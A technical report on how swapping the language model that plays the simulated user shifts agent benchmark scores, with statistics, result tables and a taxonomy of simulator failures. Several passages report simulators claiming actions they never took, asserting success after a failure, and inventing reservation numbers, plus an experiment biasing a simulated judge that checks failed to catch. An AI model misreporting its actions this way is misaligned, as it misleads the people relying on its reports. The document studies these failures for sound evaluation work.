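# How the choice of user-simulator model changes agent leaderboards

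## How a simulated user enters an agent's score

In this report, an AI agent is a language model that works through a task by talking to a user and calling tools, which are functions that do things like look up an order or cancel a flight. Leaderboards rank agents by the share of a fixed set of tasks that each one completes. In many agent benchmarks, a second language model plays the user. This model, together with its prompt and settings, is the user simulator. It receives a private description of a person and a problem, and it writes that person's side of the conversation.

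The leaderboard lists the result under the agent's name alone, although the agent and the user simulator produced the conversation together. With a different simulator, the same agent might have had a different conversation and a different result. Most of the evidence on how much this matters dates from 2026 and comes from one family of customer-service benchmarks, so we first explain how those benchmarks work.

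### One episode of τ-bench

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025) built *τ-bench* at Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents. The benchmark has two mock businesses, a shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. Each business has a database, tools that read or change it, and a written policy for the agent. Each task adds an instruction that only the simulator sees, and a list of the database changes a correct agent would make, which neither the simulator nor the agent sees.

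In one of the shop's tasks, the instruction tells the simulator to play Yusuf Rossi, who wants to exchange two items from an order. He wants to swap a mechanical keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no clicky full-size keyboard with RGB lighting, he will take one with no backlight. He is detail-oriented and wants everything dealt with in one go. The agent, in this case OpenAI's gpt-4o, does not see this instruction. Its policy requires it to verify the customer's identity, get an explicit yes before any change, and collect every item before it calls the exchange tool, because the tool works only once per order.

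The simulator opens with an order number and a request for "a couple of exchanges". The agent asks for an email address. The instruction doesn't include one, so the simulator gives a name and zip code instead, and the agent uses them to find the account. The agent then asks which items Rossi wants to exchange, and for what. The simulator mentions only the keyboard. The agent looks up the order and the stock, finds that the ideal keyboard is unavailable and offers two alternatives. The simulator picks the one with no backlight and confirms, and the agent makes the exchange. The simulator then brings up the thermostat for the first time. The agent finds a suitable one, gets confirmation and calls the exchange tool again. The tool returns an error because the order no longer counts as delivered, and the agent transfers the customer to a human. If the episode had gone more smoothly, the simulator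 would have ended the conversation itself by writing a stop marker.

Code then compares the final database with the one the correct changes would have produced. The correct changes consist of a single exchange covering both items, but the final database shows an exchange of only the keyboard, so the agent fails.

The task reward is r = r_action × r_output, where each factor is 0 or 1. r_action is 1 if the final database exactly matches the correct one, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain the facts the customer needed, such as a refund amount. The agent's wording and the number of lookups it makes don't otherwise affect the reward. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass even if it skips the confirmation that the policy requires.

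They attribute Rossi's failure to the agent, whose prompt did include the one-exchange rule. But the simulator contributed too, because it named only one item when the agent asked for items in the plural. A simulator that took "in one go" more literally would have named both, and the same agent, still overlooking the rule, would quite likely have put both into one call and passed.

### From pass or fail to a score

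The headline number on a τ-bench leaderboard is pass^1, the average reward over tasks. Yao and colleagues added pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent trials of the same task. (The older pass@k, from code generation, asks only for one success in k.) If an agent has c successes in n trials of a task, the estimate is

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k),

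where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n.

Suppose an agent tries two tasks four times each and succeeds 4 times on one and 2 times on the other. Its pass^1 is (4/4 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. Its pass^2 is (6/6 + 1/6)/2 = 0.58, and its pass^4 is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.50. An agent that succeeds 3 times out of 4 on both tasks has the same pass^1, but its pass^2 is 0.50 and its pass^4 is zero. In practice, gpt-4o had a pass^1 of about 61% in the shop but a pass^8 below 25%.

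In Yao and colleagues' experiments, the variation between trials that pass^k measures came largely from the simulated customer, who put the same request in different words or a different order. The researchers set the agent's temperature, which governs randomness in a model's output, to 0 and the simulator's to 1, and the database tools are deterministic. A simulator that varied less could presumably raise an agent's pass^8 with no change in the agent.

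Repeated trials are also the main reason for having a model play the user. Eight trials of the shop's 115 tasks take 920 conversations. The simulated customers would cost about $210 at the $0.23 per task that Yao and colleagues paid for their gpt-4 simulator. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a successor with a third business, puts the cost of one run through all its tasks at roughly $40, including the agent. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) points out that recruiting people for every evaluation is expensive and makes comparisons hard to repeat. Recorded conversations are cheap and repeatable, but they contain no reply to a question that the original agent never asked.

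### What the simulator controls

A simulated user most obviously affects an agent's score by controlling what the agent learns and when. The τ²-bench prompt tells the simulator to release facts progressively and to wait until the agent asks, but simulators don't always comply. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) checked seven simulators against the benchmark's instructions. In one case of premature disclosure, Qwen3.6-35B opened a phone-support call with the customer's name and number before the agent had asked for either. The agent passed, but gathering that information was part of what the task was supposed to test.

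The simulator must also approve any exchange, because the shop's policy requires the customer's consent, and it can approve too easily. In another of the published episodes, a customer wants a dimmer lamp, and the simulator accepts the agent's recommendation without checking the lamp's features. A more careful customer would have given the agent a second chance to correct its recommendation.

The simulator also controls when the conversation ends. When it writes its stop marker, the database freezes and scoring begins, even if the agent had more actions to take. In the retail and airline domains, the simulator can't see the agent's tool calls, so it has to rely on the agent's statement that a refund went through. In τ²-bench, it has separate stop markers for a satisfied goal, a transfer to another agent, and a situation that its instruction doesn't cover. According to Sierra's *τ²-bench*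 announcement, the company found premature endings, among other failures, when it audited its simulators.

In τ²-bench's third business, a telecom company, the simulator can act as well as talk, which Barres and colleagues call dual control. In their worked example, a customer's phone shows "No Service" because airplane mode is on and the SIM card is loose. The agent can read the customer's account but cannot operate the phone, so it has to ask the customer to check the network status, turn airplane mode off and reseat the card. The simulator carries out each step by calling its own tools, which also help it stick to the facts. The task counts as solved if the phone ends up connected.

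This makes the agent's result depend on what the simulator does as well as on what it writes. Jain and Sandhu quote a simulator, Gemma-26B, that said it was turning airplane mode off but never called the tool, so the phone stayed in airplane mode and the agent was misinformed. Even a cooperative simulated user lowers the agent's score considerably. When Barres and colleagues removed the user and gave the agent all the phone's tools, gpt-4.1 scored 18 points higher and o4-mini 25 points higher than when they had to guide a user. The simulator's prompt matters as well as its model. Agents tended to do better with a customer described as an office administrator at ease with phones than with one described as an anxious retired librarian.

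It is less clear how often the simulator alone decides the outcome of an episode. Yao and colleagues read 50 failed airline episodes for each of four ways of running the simulator, and attributed 2 to 4% of the failures to it. Barres and colleagues had annotators read 100 airline conversations, regardless of outcome, and found that a simulator error had made the task impossible to complete in 13 of them. Their agent failed about 44% of airline tasks, so the simulator would account for about three in ten failures. The two studies used different models and different standards for reading the conversations, and neither sample is large. Even so, the higher figure makes it hard to justify blaming the agent for a failed episode by default.

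### Who produces the score

In the benchmarks discussed so far, the simulator talks, and perhaps acts, while code computes the score. Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, the current version, adds a banking domain and live voice calls. Its banking tasks are still scored on whether the right updates reached the database, regardless of how well the conversation went. The simulator can therefore affect the score only through what it says or does during the task, not by rating the agent.

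In other benchmarks, a language model's opinion is part of the score. A model that scores a transcript is a judge, which is a separate role from the simulator even when one model does both. A single framework can include both tasks that need a judge and tasks that don't. Barres and colleagues allow tasks to include plain-language conditions that ordinary code can't check, such as that the agent diagnosed the cause of the problem, but their telecom tasks use none. Jain and Sandhu also use a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, but it scores the simulator's conduct and doesn't affect the agent's reward.

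Zhou and colleagues study tasks where the user's opinion matters more. Their agents build web apps, games and design assets, and the simulated user inspects the work, then asks for changes or accepts it. In one experiment they told the simulator to favour a particular agent by excusing its errors, accepting imperfect work and giving warmer feedback. The agents' scores and ranks shifted. They tested three existing methods for checking simulators, and none detected the bias. The experiment shows that where the user's verdict counts, changing the simulator can change the marking standard as well as the conversation. It isn't evidence that simulators favour particular agents without being told to. Results from benchmarks that rely on the user's verdict don't carry over directly to τ-bench, or the other way round.

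### The table of agents and simulators

The effect of simulator choice can be shown in a table with a row for each agent and a column for each simulator. Each cell holds the agent's success rate with that simulator, and the tasks are the same throughout. A published leaderboard is normally a single column of this table. A simulator swap adds a second column by rerunning the same agents on the same tasks with only the simulator changed.

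Here is an invented example, with success rates in per cent. Simulator 1 is the one the leaderboard has been using.

| | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 | Simulator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60 | 68 | 63 |
| Agent B | 55 | 63 | 68 |
| A's lead over B | +5 | +5 | −5 |

Compared with the first column, Simulator 2 raises both agents' scores by 8 points. Anyone who compares Agent A's new 68 with its old 60 will wrongly think that it has improved, but A still leads B by 5 points. Simulator 3 also raises scores by 8 points on average over the first column, but A gains 3 and B gains 13, which puts B ahead.

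The two cases come apart if each cell is written as a sum:

score of agent i with simulator j = m + a_i + u_j + g_ij

Here m is the overall average, a_i is how much better or worse agent i does than average, u_j is how generous simulator j is to everybody, and g_ij is whatever is left over for that particular pair. (Real cells also contain sampling noise, ignored for the moment.) Subtract B's score from A's within one column and u_j drops out:

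A's lead with simulator j = (a_A − a_B) + (g_Aj − g_Bj)

A simulator that raises or lowers every agent's score equally changes the absolute success rates but not the ranking. Only the leftover term, called the agent–simulator interaction, can change the ranking. In the example, switching to Simulator 3 raises A's score by 3 points and B's by 13, so A goes from 5 points ahead to 5 points behind. If A had gained 6 and B had gained 10, there would still have been an interaction, but A would have kept a 1-point lead. An interaction reverses two agents only if it is larger than the gap between them, so agents with nearly equal scores are the easiest to reverse. Some interaction is bound to appear near the top of the scale, because an agent at 96% has no room to gain 8 points.

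Jain and Sandhu's main experiment fills in one row of this table. They ran one agent, GPT-5.5, with seven simulators on 375 tasks, and its average reward moved by 15.2 points. This is good evidence that the choice of simulator changes score levels, but it doesn't show whether rankings change. Every other agent's score might move by the same 15 points, or half the leaderboard might change places. Estimating an interaction between agent and simulator takes at least two of each, and Jain and Sandhu list a second fixed agent among the next tests to run.

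## Measuring how far a score moves when only the simulator changes

The smallest experiment on simulator choice runs one agent with several simulators, filling in one row of the table of agents and simulators. It measures how much that agent's score depends on which model plays the user.

### Setting up the swap

Only the simulator's model should change. The agent's model version, prompt, temperature and reasoning setting should stay fixed, as should the tasks, starting databases, tool code, policy, turn limit and scoring. *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of how well assistants clarify research problems in computational science, tests three simulator models on the same 80 cases while keeping the assistant, the judge and the simulator's prompt template fixed. *HAS-Bench* (2026) makes a similar comparison with four simulators and 60 tasks.

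The simulator's prompt is easy to change by accident, because a new model often seems to need slightly different wording. If the prompt changes along with the model, nobody can tell which of the two moved the score. Even a small change to the prompt might matter. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) gave the simulated customer a first name and a home city. With gpt-4o as both agent and customer on 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks, the agent succeeded 55.6% of the time with Indian customers, 51.1% with Kenyan ones and 47.8% with Nigerian ones. With only 18 tasks, chance may explain much of the difference.

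The next step is to repeat the runs, because two runs of the same setup rarely give the same score. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve setups of coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. The best and worst runs within a setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't help, because the software that serves the models isn't fully deterministic. Those tasks had no simulated user. A simulated user adds a second source of randomness, so anyone running a leaderboard that uses one has to measure the noise on that leaderboard.

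It's best to alternate between simulators rather than finish all the runs with one before starting the next. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists changes in the configuration and version of tool servers among the sources of variation between trials. If each simulator runs in a separate week and such a change happens halfway through, it will look like an effect of the simulator. It's also useful to save the result of every task in every run, since the most sensitive test needs these results.

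### Four simulators and a nine-point gap

In their main simulator swap, Seshadri and colleagues kept gpt-4o as the agent and ran all 115 retail tasks three times with each of four simulators.

| Simulator | Mean success rate (%) | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0 | 3.3 |
| gpt-4o | 67.8 | 1.2 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3 | 1.9 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9 | 3.5 |

The same agent scores 8.9 points higher with Sonnet 4.5 as its customer than with Sonnet 3.7. To judge whether chance could have produced this gap, compare it with its standard error, which is the typical amount by which the gap would vary if someone repeated the experiment with nothing changed. If s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations between runs and R is the number of runs with each simulator, then

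standard error of the gap = √(s₁²/R + s₂²/R) = √(3.3²/3 + 3.5²/3) ≈ 2.8 points.

The gap is therefore 3.2 standard errors. Anything above about 2 would be fairly convincing if the two simulators had been chosen in advance and run many times, but neither is true here. Four simulators make six pairs, and this gap is the largest of the six, so it would tend to look large even if agents scored the same on average with all four. Three runs also give only a crude estimate of a standard deviation. A t-test that allows for the small number of runs gives a p-value of about 0.03 for this pair on its own. Multiplying by six, to allow for picking the largest gap, raises it to about 0.2, which is not convincing evidence of a difference between the simulators.

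A more powerful test is possible if we assume that the noise is about the same with every simulator. Averaging the four variances gives a common standard deviation of 2.7 points and a standard error of 2.2 for the gap, which makes the gap 4.1 standard errors. Tukey's test, which is meant for the largest difference in a set, requires at least 3.2 standard errors for four simulators with three runs each. Under this assumption, the gap is statistically significant, and so is the 8.1-point gap between gpt-4o and Sonnet 4.5. The gaps between the other four pairs are not.

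The standard deviations in the table differ, but with three runs each, two as far apart as 1.2 and 3.3 turn up by chance almost a quarter of the time. The difference is therefore only a weak objection to pooling them. It is equally weak support for Seshadri and colleagues' suggestion that results vary less with gpt-4o as the simulator because agent and user are more closely aligned.

This analysis covers only reruns of the same 115 tasks, which is the right comparison for a leaderboard with a fixed task set. Claiming that agents generally score higher on retail tasks when Sonnet 4.5 simulates the customer would require treating the tasks as a sample too, which increases the uncertainty.

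### Seven simulators, one run each

Jain and Sandhu swapped more simulators on more tasks, but ran each task only once per simulator. The table below shows the GPT-5.5 agent's pass rates in per cent, with the unweighted average of the four domains in the last column.

| Simulator | Telecom (114 tasks) | Airline (50) | Retail (114) | Banking (97) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 96.5 | 88.0 | 88.6 | 45.4 | 79.6 |
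| Sonnet-4-6 | 94.7 | 88.0 | 85.1 | 45.8 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 89.5 | 92.0 | 86.0 | 44.3 | 77.9 |
| Gemma-31B | 91.2 | 84.0 | 76.3 | 43.3 | 73.7 |
| Gemma-26B | 83.3 | 88.0 | 72.8 | 43.8 | 72.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 94.7 | 80.0 | 71.9 | 41.2 | 72.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 89.5 | 64.0 | 58.8 | 45.4 | 64.4 |
| Highest minus lowest | 13.2 | 28.0 | 29.8 | 4.6 | 15.2 |
| Gap in standard errors | 3.4 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 0.6 | 4.8 |

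The last row is worked out here from the pass rates. With a single run there is no standard deviation between runs to put into the formula. But each task is either a pass or a fail, so the pass rates themselves give a standard error. For pass rates p₁ and p₂ on n tasks,

standard error of the gap = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n).

For retail, the standard error of the gap is √(0.588 × 0.412/114 + 0.886 × 0.114/114) = 0.055, or 5.5 points, and the 29.8-point gap is 5.4 times as large. Seven simulators make 21 pairs, so the largest gap needs to be about 3 standard errors before chance is an unlikely explanation. The retail gap is far above that threshold, and the telecom and airline gaps are somewhat above it.

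In banking, the agent passed between 40 and 44 tasks with every simulator, a difference well within the noise. Jain and Sandhu leave banking out when they describe the spread, because rewards there were low throughout. Perhaps the agent fails most banking tasks for reasons unrelated to the customer, but their experiment doesn't test this.

The formula treats the two pass rates as if they came from different tasks. Since the tasks are the same, a paired test is better. Let b be the number of tasks that the agent passes only with the first simulator, and c the number that it passes only with the second. Then

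gap = (b − c)/n, with standard error √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n.

Neither count includes tasks with the same result under both simulators. A task that is hard with one simulator is usually hard with the other, so pairing normally reduces the standard error. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, recommends Miller's 2024 paper on language-model evaluations as a guide to such comparisons.

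Jain and Sandhu's published pass rates limit the possible values of b and c but don't give them exactly. On retail, the agent passed 101 tasks with Gemini-3.5-Flash and 67 with GPT-5.4-mini, so b − c = 34. It failed only 13 tasks with Gemini-3.5-Flash, so c is at most 13. The gap is 7.0 standard errors if c is 0 and 4.8 if c is 13, which is too large to be chance in either case. For simulators with closer scores, whether the gap is real would depend on how much the failures overlap, so the result of each task is worth saving.

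The 15.2-point spread comes from a mean that gives each domain equal weight, so one airline task counts for more than two retail tasks. If every task counts equally, the same two simulators are 14.4 points apart. Excluding GPT-5.4-mini matters more, because the means with the other six simulators run from 72.0% to 79.6%, a spread of 7.6 points. The gap between the highest and lowest score also tends to grow as more simulators are tried, so a study with seven will usually report a larger gap than one with three. Publishing the score with every simulator is more informative than publishing only the gap.

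Another simulator swap on τ²-bench also moved a retail score by more than 20 points. *Rufus-Air* (2026), with four episodes per task, reports that the agent GLM-4.5-Air scored 57.0% on retail with Sonnet 4 as the customer and 80.7% with Sonnet 5. As in Seshadri and colleagues' experiment, the agent did better with a newer Sonnet. But newer simulators don't always raise scores. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, gave lower scores than the older GPT-4.1-mini. If a leaderboard upgrades its simulator whenever a new version comes out, its scores are therefore likely to jump, either up or down.

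### Two benchmarks with a small spread

*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) concludes that its user simulator is stable whichever model runs it. The benchmark has 516 tasks in simulated versions of everyday apps such as Amazon and Spotify. The agent, GPT-5.5 writing code, passes a task if it makes the right changes in the apps and asks the user every necessary question. A stricter score counts a scenario only if the agent passes every variant of it.

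| Simulator | Tasks passed (%) | Scenarios passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39.2 | 22.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.8 | 23.5 |
| GPT-5 | 44.5 | 25.5 |

Chen and colleagues summarise these columns with standard deviations of 2.2 and 1.4 points, calculated across the three simulators rather than between repeated runs. The 2.2 is not directly comparable with a 15-point spread, which is a gap between highest and lowest scores. That gap is 5.3 points for the task scores in this table. The standard deviation across simulators is 3.5 points in Seshadri and colleagues' table and 4.9 points for the means in Jain and Sandhu's. The spread in AppWorld-UL is therefore smaller, but by less than comparing 2.2 with 15 suggests.

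The 5.3-point gap may also be noise. The single-run formula gives a standard error of 3.1 points, so the gap is 1.7 standard errors. The true standard error may be larger, because many tasks are variants of the same scenario and tend to pass or fail together. The data are compatible with either no simulator effect or a gap of 10 points.

Still, the benchmark's design gives some reason to expect a small effect. A τ-bench simulator steers the whole conversation, but in AppWorld-UL the agent gets the task directly and can message the user when it needs help. The simulator checks each message against a list of questions with answers. If one matches, it gives the answer in its own words. Otherwise, it replies with something like "Find/Decide it yourself". It can't make new requests or end the episode early. Most tasks need only one to three answers from the list. Chen and colleagues read 312 replies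 by their default simulator and judged only 4 to be wrong.

The user's information can change the agent's success rate by up to 65 points in these tasks, even though the spread between simulators is small. When Chen and colleagues told the simulator to refuse all information, the success rate fell from 41.8% to 12.8%. When they gave the agent all the answers at the start, it rose to 78.1%. If the simulators' effects really are small, the most likely reason is that all three gave the agent nearly the same information. The fixed list of answers would explain that, but this is conjecture, because nobody has run the same tasks with both a constrained and a free simulator.

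Another possible explanation is that all three simulators are OpenAI models, which may behave more like one another than the mixed groups in the other two studies. The benchmark also uses the simulator's matching of questions to check that the agent asked everything necessary. Swapping the simulator therefore changes a small part of the scoring, which could either add to the spread or hide some of it.

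A second benchmark makes the fixed list look less essential. For *BizAgentBench*, Zhao, Tong and colleagues (2026) built 50 long tasks from the procedures of a payments company. Their simulator has a freer role. It answers from a description of the customer, approves transactions and uses ten tools of its own. They ran a Qwen3.8-27B agent three times with each of four simulators, and its success rate stayed between 30.7% and 36.0%. They describe the agent's performance as relatively robust to the choice of simulator.

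That gap is also 5.3 points, and 50 tasks are too few to interpret it. If the 150 runs with each simulator are treated as independent, the standard error of the gap is about 5.4 points. An experiment of this size would probably have failed to detect a gap as large as the 8.9 points that Seshadri and colleagues found. A small spread is evidence of robustness only if the experiment could have detected a large one, so a claim that the simulator doesn't matter should also include a standard error.

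### What else changed with the simulator

A gap of many standard errors is unlikely to be chance, but the choice of model may not be its only cause. Jain and Sandhu set every simulator's temperature to 1.0, but their reasoning settings differed. GPT-5.4-mini ran at high reasoning effort, Qwen3.6-35B had its thinking mode on, Gemini-3.5-Flash used its default, and the two Gemma models had thinking off. GPT-4.1-mini has no thinking mode. Sonnet-4-6 ran without extended thinking because the software didn't pass that setting on. Each row of their table therefore reflects both a model and its setting, and GPT-5.4-mini at low effort might have given the agent a different score. Reasoning doesn't explain the scores in any simple way, since the two simulators that definitely had it on gave the agent its lowest and third-highest means.

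Some simulators may also have seen the tasks during training. OpenAI released gpt-4o in May 2024, a month before τ-bench appeared, but Sonnet 4.5 came out after the benchmark. Seshadri and colleagues note that they can't separate the effect of a more capable simulator from that of earlier exposure to the benchmark. They don't say how exposure would help the agent, but a simulator that has learned the expected outcome might steer the conversation towards it, for instance by naming exactly the product that the scoring code checks for. Repeating the swap on newly written tasks would help test this. If agents no longer scored higher with Sonnet 4.5 as the simulator, exposure to the old tasks would be the more likely explanation.

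Even with matched settings and fresh tasks, two models differ in more than one way. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), a study of training agents with simulated users, first tried to create stronger and weaker users by switching between a smaller and a larger model. The researchers abandoned this approach because each switch changed several features of the conversation at once. They then kept one simulator and directly controlled how much of the user's information reached the agent. A leaderboard operator who only wants to know how a new simulator would change the scores doesn't need to separate these differences, because switching simulators would introduce all of them together.

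Jain and Sandhu ran each task only once with each simulator, which also limits their results. One run is enough to establish the large gap on retail. But if the agent fails a task with one simulator and passes it with another, we can't tell whether it would have passed on a second attempt with the first. Simulators with similar scores can't be ranked either. On retail, the agent passed 98 tasks with Qwen3.6-35B and 97 with Sonnet-4-6, which isn't evidence that either is more generous. We also can't tell from one run whether something unrelated to the simulator, such as a provider's update, affected all the conversations in a column. Jain and Sandhu list repeated runs on telecom among their next steps.

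The number of runs needed depends on the smallest gap that matters. If s is the standard deviation between runs and d is the gap in points, an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level takes roughly

R = 2 × (2.8 × s/d)²

runs with each simulator. With the 2.7 points of noise in Seshadri and colleagues' experiment, that means 2 runs for a 9-point gap, 5 runs for a 5-point gap and 13 runs for a 3-point gap. These figures are for one pair chosen in advance, and they are slightly too low when R is very small, because the noise itself is then hard to estimate. Thirteen runs of 115 tasks come to about 1,500 conversations per simulator, so most leaderboards won't be able to tell whether two simulators differ by only 2 or 3 points.

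## Finding out why the score moved

When a score moves by more than noise can explain, the next step is to read transcripts, starting with the tasks whose result changed. For example, when GPT-5.4-mini replaces Gemini-3.5-Flash as the retail customer, between 34 and 47 of the GPT-5.5 agent's tasks go from a pass to a fail. Comparing the two conversations for each of these tasks can show where the customers' messages first differed in a way that affected what the agent could do. One customer may have named both items while the other named only one, or one may have said goodbye before the refund went through.

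With one run per simulator, some of the changes in task results will be luck. If there are several runs, it makes sense to start with tasks that the agent usually passes with one simulator and usually fails with the other. It also helps to mix in conversations whose result didn't change, and to read them all without knowing the results. Simulators make plenty of mistakes in conversations that the agent passes, so someone who reads only the failures will tend to assume that every simulator mistake caused one.

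### Checking a simulator against its instructions

Nobody can read several thousand conversations this way. Jain and Sandhu automate part of the work with their User Fidelity Score (UFS), which measures functional fidelity, or how far the simulator does what the benchmark's instructions tell it to do. Each task has a list of criteria that the simulator either meets or doesn't. A criterion for the customer with the mechanical keyboard might be that he doesn't accept one without clicky switches. Some criteria concern situations that never arise in a given conversation, and these don't count. For conversation i, and for N conversations in all,

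f_i = 1 if the simulator meets every applicable criterion, and 0 otherwise

UFS = (f_1 + f_2 + … + f_N)/N.

A single failed criterion therefore fails the whole conversation. Tasks have 5.7 criteria on average. If all of them apply, a simulator that meets each one 97% of the time, independently of the others, will score about 0.97^5.7 = 0.84. Gemma-31B, the second most faithful of the seven simulators, scored roughly this. Scores ranged from 0.60 for the least faithful, GPT-5.4-mini, to 0.86 for the most faithful, Gemini-3.5-Flash.

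Claude Opus 4.8 writes four to eight criteria for each task, using the simulator's private instruction, the general rules for simulators, the list of tools the user has, and one sample conversation. The sample only shows what kinds of situation can come up, while the instruction and rules determine what counts as correct. Each criterion must quote the passage it is based on, concern only the user, and be possible to show false from a transcript. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then reviews each task's criteria for problems such as overlap or a demand that no simulator could meet.

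Claude Opus 4.8 also grades one criterion at a time and isn't told which model played the user. The score doesn't include whether the agent passed or failed. Jain and Sandhu didn't test Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 as simulators, because both models had contributed to the criteria.

The score doesn't measure how much a simulator resembles a person. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 awkward habits of people talking to AI assistants, including declining to answer a clarifying question. A simulator that did the same would probably fail a criterion. But the instructions are a convenient standard for explaining a shift between two simulators, because both received the same ones.

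### Four families of failure

Jain and Sandhu sort the failures into four families. One is premature disclosure, as when the phone customer opened the call by giving a name and number the agent hadn't asked for. This family also includes reciting the whole instruction at once and suggesting a diagnosis before the agent has checked anything.

In goal deviation, the simulator stops pursuing the goal it was given. It may end the conversation early, accept an outcome that its instruction rules out, or give up. Kim, Singh and colleagues (2025) describe an example in *PIPA*, a protocol for evaluating agents stage by stage. A simulated customer was supposed to book particular seats, but the agent ignored the request and left the seats out when it asked the customer to confirm the booking. The simulator should have raised them again but didn't.

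Ungrounded claims have no basis in the instruction or in what the simulator's tools returned. In one telecom conversation, Gemma-26B tried to send a picture message and said "Oh! It worked!", although the last check had reported a failure. Agents can also provoke such claims. Kim and colleagues describe a simulated customer who was told not to remember the reservation number. The simulator first said it didn't remember, but when the agent insisted on a number, it made up several.

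The last family, missed information, covers simulators that withhold something the agent asks for or skip an action it requests. In some of Kim and colleagues' conversations, the instruction gave the customer's name without saying that it was also the user ID, and the simulator didn't infer this, so an agent that asks for the ID may not get it. Kim and colleagues class this as a misinterpretation and partly blame the instruction's wording.

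### The common failure and the costly one

To see which failures matter for the agent's score, Jain and Sandhu compared conversations with and without each kind of failure. They did this separately for each simulator in each domain, wherever both groups had at least five conversations, and then averaged the differences.

Goal deviation was rare, with 134 cases among 2,618 scored conversations, but the agent's pass rate was 52 points lower where it occurred. Premature disclosure was the most common failure, with 480 cases, and the pass rate was only 4 points lower where it occurred. The 4-point difference is an average, and the results were mixed, with a median difference of 3 points in the agent's favour.

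The result for premature disclosure makes sense because the reward depends on how the task ends, and an agent that is given a phone number too early has the same number it would have asked for. But the conversation tests the agent less. In conversations that the agent passed, it made 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions when the simulator disclosed too much, and both numbers fell for all seven simulators. The agent, GPT-5.5, is strong and would usually have asked for the missing facts anyway. A weaker agent that forgets to ask might gain more from an over-helpful customer, but Jain and Sandhu tested only one agent.

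Part of the 52-point difference for goal deviation may arise because the agent's mistakes cause the simulator to deviate. A simulator can accept a bad outcome only if the agent offers one, and it may give up because the agent is already stuck. One way to test this is to return to just before the deviation, replace the simulator's message with one that follows the instruction, and let the agent continue from there several times. If the agent now usually passes, the deviation probably caused the original failure.

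Because disclosure is so common and affects the reward so little, the reward is a poor guide to whether a simulator followed its instructions. Of the conversations that the agent passed, 24.4% contained at least one violation. On telecom, the agent passed 108 of 114 tasks with each of two simulators, Sonnet-4-6 and GPT-4.1-mini, for a reward of 0.947. But GPT-4.1-mini met every applicable criterion in 84 of the 114 conversations (a UFS of 0.737), while Sonnet-4-6 did so in 54 (0.474).

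Across all seven simulators, the correlation between average reward and average UFS is about 0.50, calculated here from Jain and Sandhu's table. Seven simulators are too few to show whether the two are related, as the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.9. The correlation drops to zero without GPT-5.4-mini, which is lowest on both measures.

Conversation length is more closely related to fidelity. The agent's average number of turns correlates with UFS at 0.955, and the confidence interval stays above 0.7 even with only seven data points. Turns can be counted from the logs without a judge, so a sudden drop in turns after a swap is an easy way to spot that the new simulator may be revealing too much or ending conversations too early.

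A single UFS figure also doesn't show what kind of mistakes a simulator makes. When Jain and Sandhu dropped the disclosure criteria, Qwen3.6-35B rose from sixth place to third and Gemma-26B fell from fourth to last. Qwen3.6-35B's low score therefore comes largely from disclosure failures, which rarely affect the reward, and GPT-5.5 did well when Qwen3.6-35B played the customer. Anyone trying to explain a change in reward should look at the other three families first.

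### What fidelity leaves unexplained

Violations probably don't account for the whole retail gap between Gemini-3.5-Flash and GPT-5.4-mini. In the 113 retail conversations scored for fidelity for each simulator, Gemini-3.5-Flash broke an instruction in 8 and GPT-5.4-mini in 32. If all 24 extra violations were goal deviations, and each reduced the agent's chance of passing by the average 52 percentage points, the agent would pass about 12 fewer tasks with GPT-5.4-mini. It passed 34 fewer.

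GPT-5.4-mini's violations may have done more damage than average, or the grader may have missed some. The two simulators may also have behaved differently without breaking any instruction, for instance, if one named two items for exchange together and the other named them one at a time. Two simulators with perfect fidelity scores could therefore still give an agent different rewards.

The grader, Claude Opus 4.8, misses some failures. In telecom, the correct solution lists the changes the user has to make on their phone, so code can check whether the simulator made them. Jain and Sandhu ran this check on 658 conversations and found 54 in which the simulator had missed a required change. In 23 of those, the grader had passed the simulator on every applicable criterion. Some of these may not be grading errors, because an agent that never asks for a change is also at fault. Counting the missed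 changes would alter each simulator's telecom UFS by 0.009 to 0.070 without affecting the simulators' order.

Claude Opus 4.8 both wrote the criteria and applied them, so if it misreads an instruction, it may make the same mistake twice. In a small human check, one of the two researchers read ten tasks from beginning to end and another 50 criteria or judgments, and they changed the procedure twice because of problems this revealed. Jain and Sandhu call for a blinded study with several raters. Until then, the large differences in UFS are more trustworthy than the small ones, such as the 0.007 between Gemma-26B and GPT-4.1-mini.

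### Deciding who caused a failure

UFS shows whether a simulator broke its instructions. Several other studies measure how often simulators make mistakes or cause an agent to fail, but their percentages aren't interchangeable.

Kim and colleagues read 50 conversations from τ-bench's airline domain and checked everything the simulated customer wrote against its instruction. The customer departed from the instruction in 11 of them (22%), though this didn't always make the agent fail. The customer was simulated by gpt-4o, now an old model, so the rate is mainly of historical interest. Kim and colleagues also found that a language-model judge missed many of the simulator's failures. Barres and colleagues report a lower figure, 13%, which counts only errors that made the task impossible.

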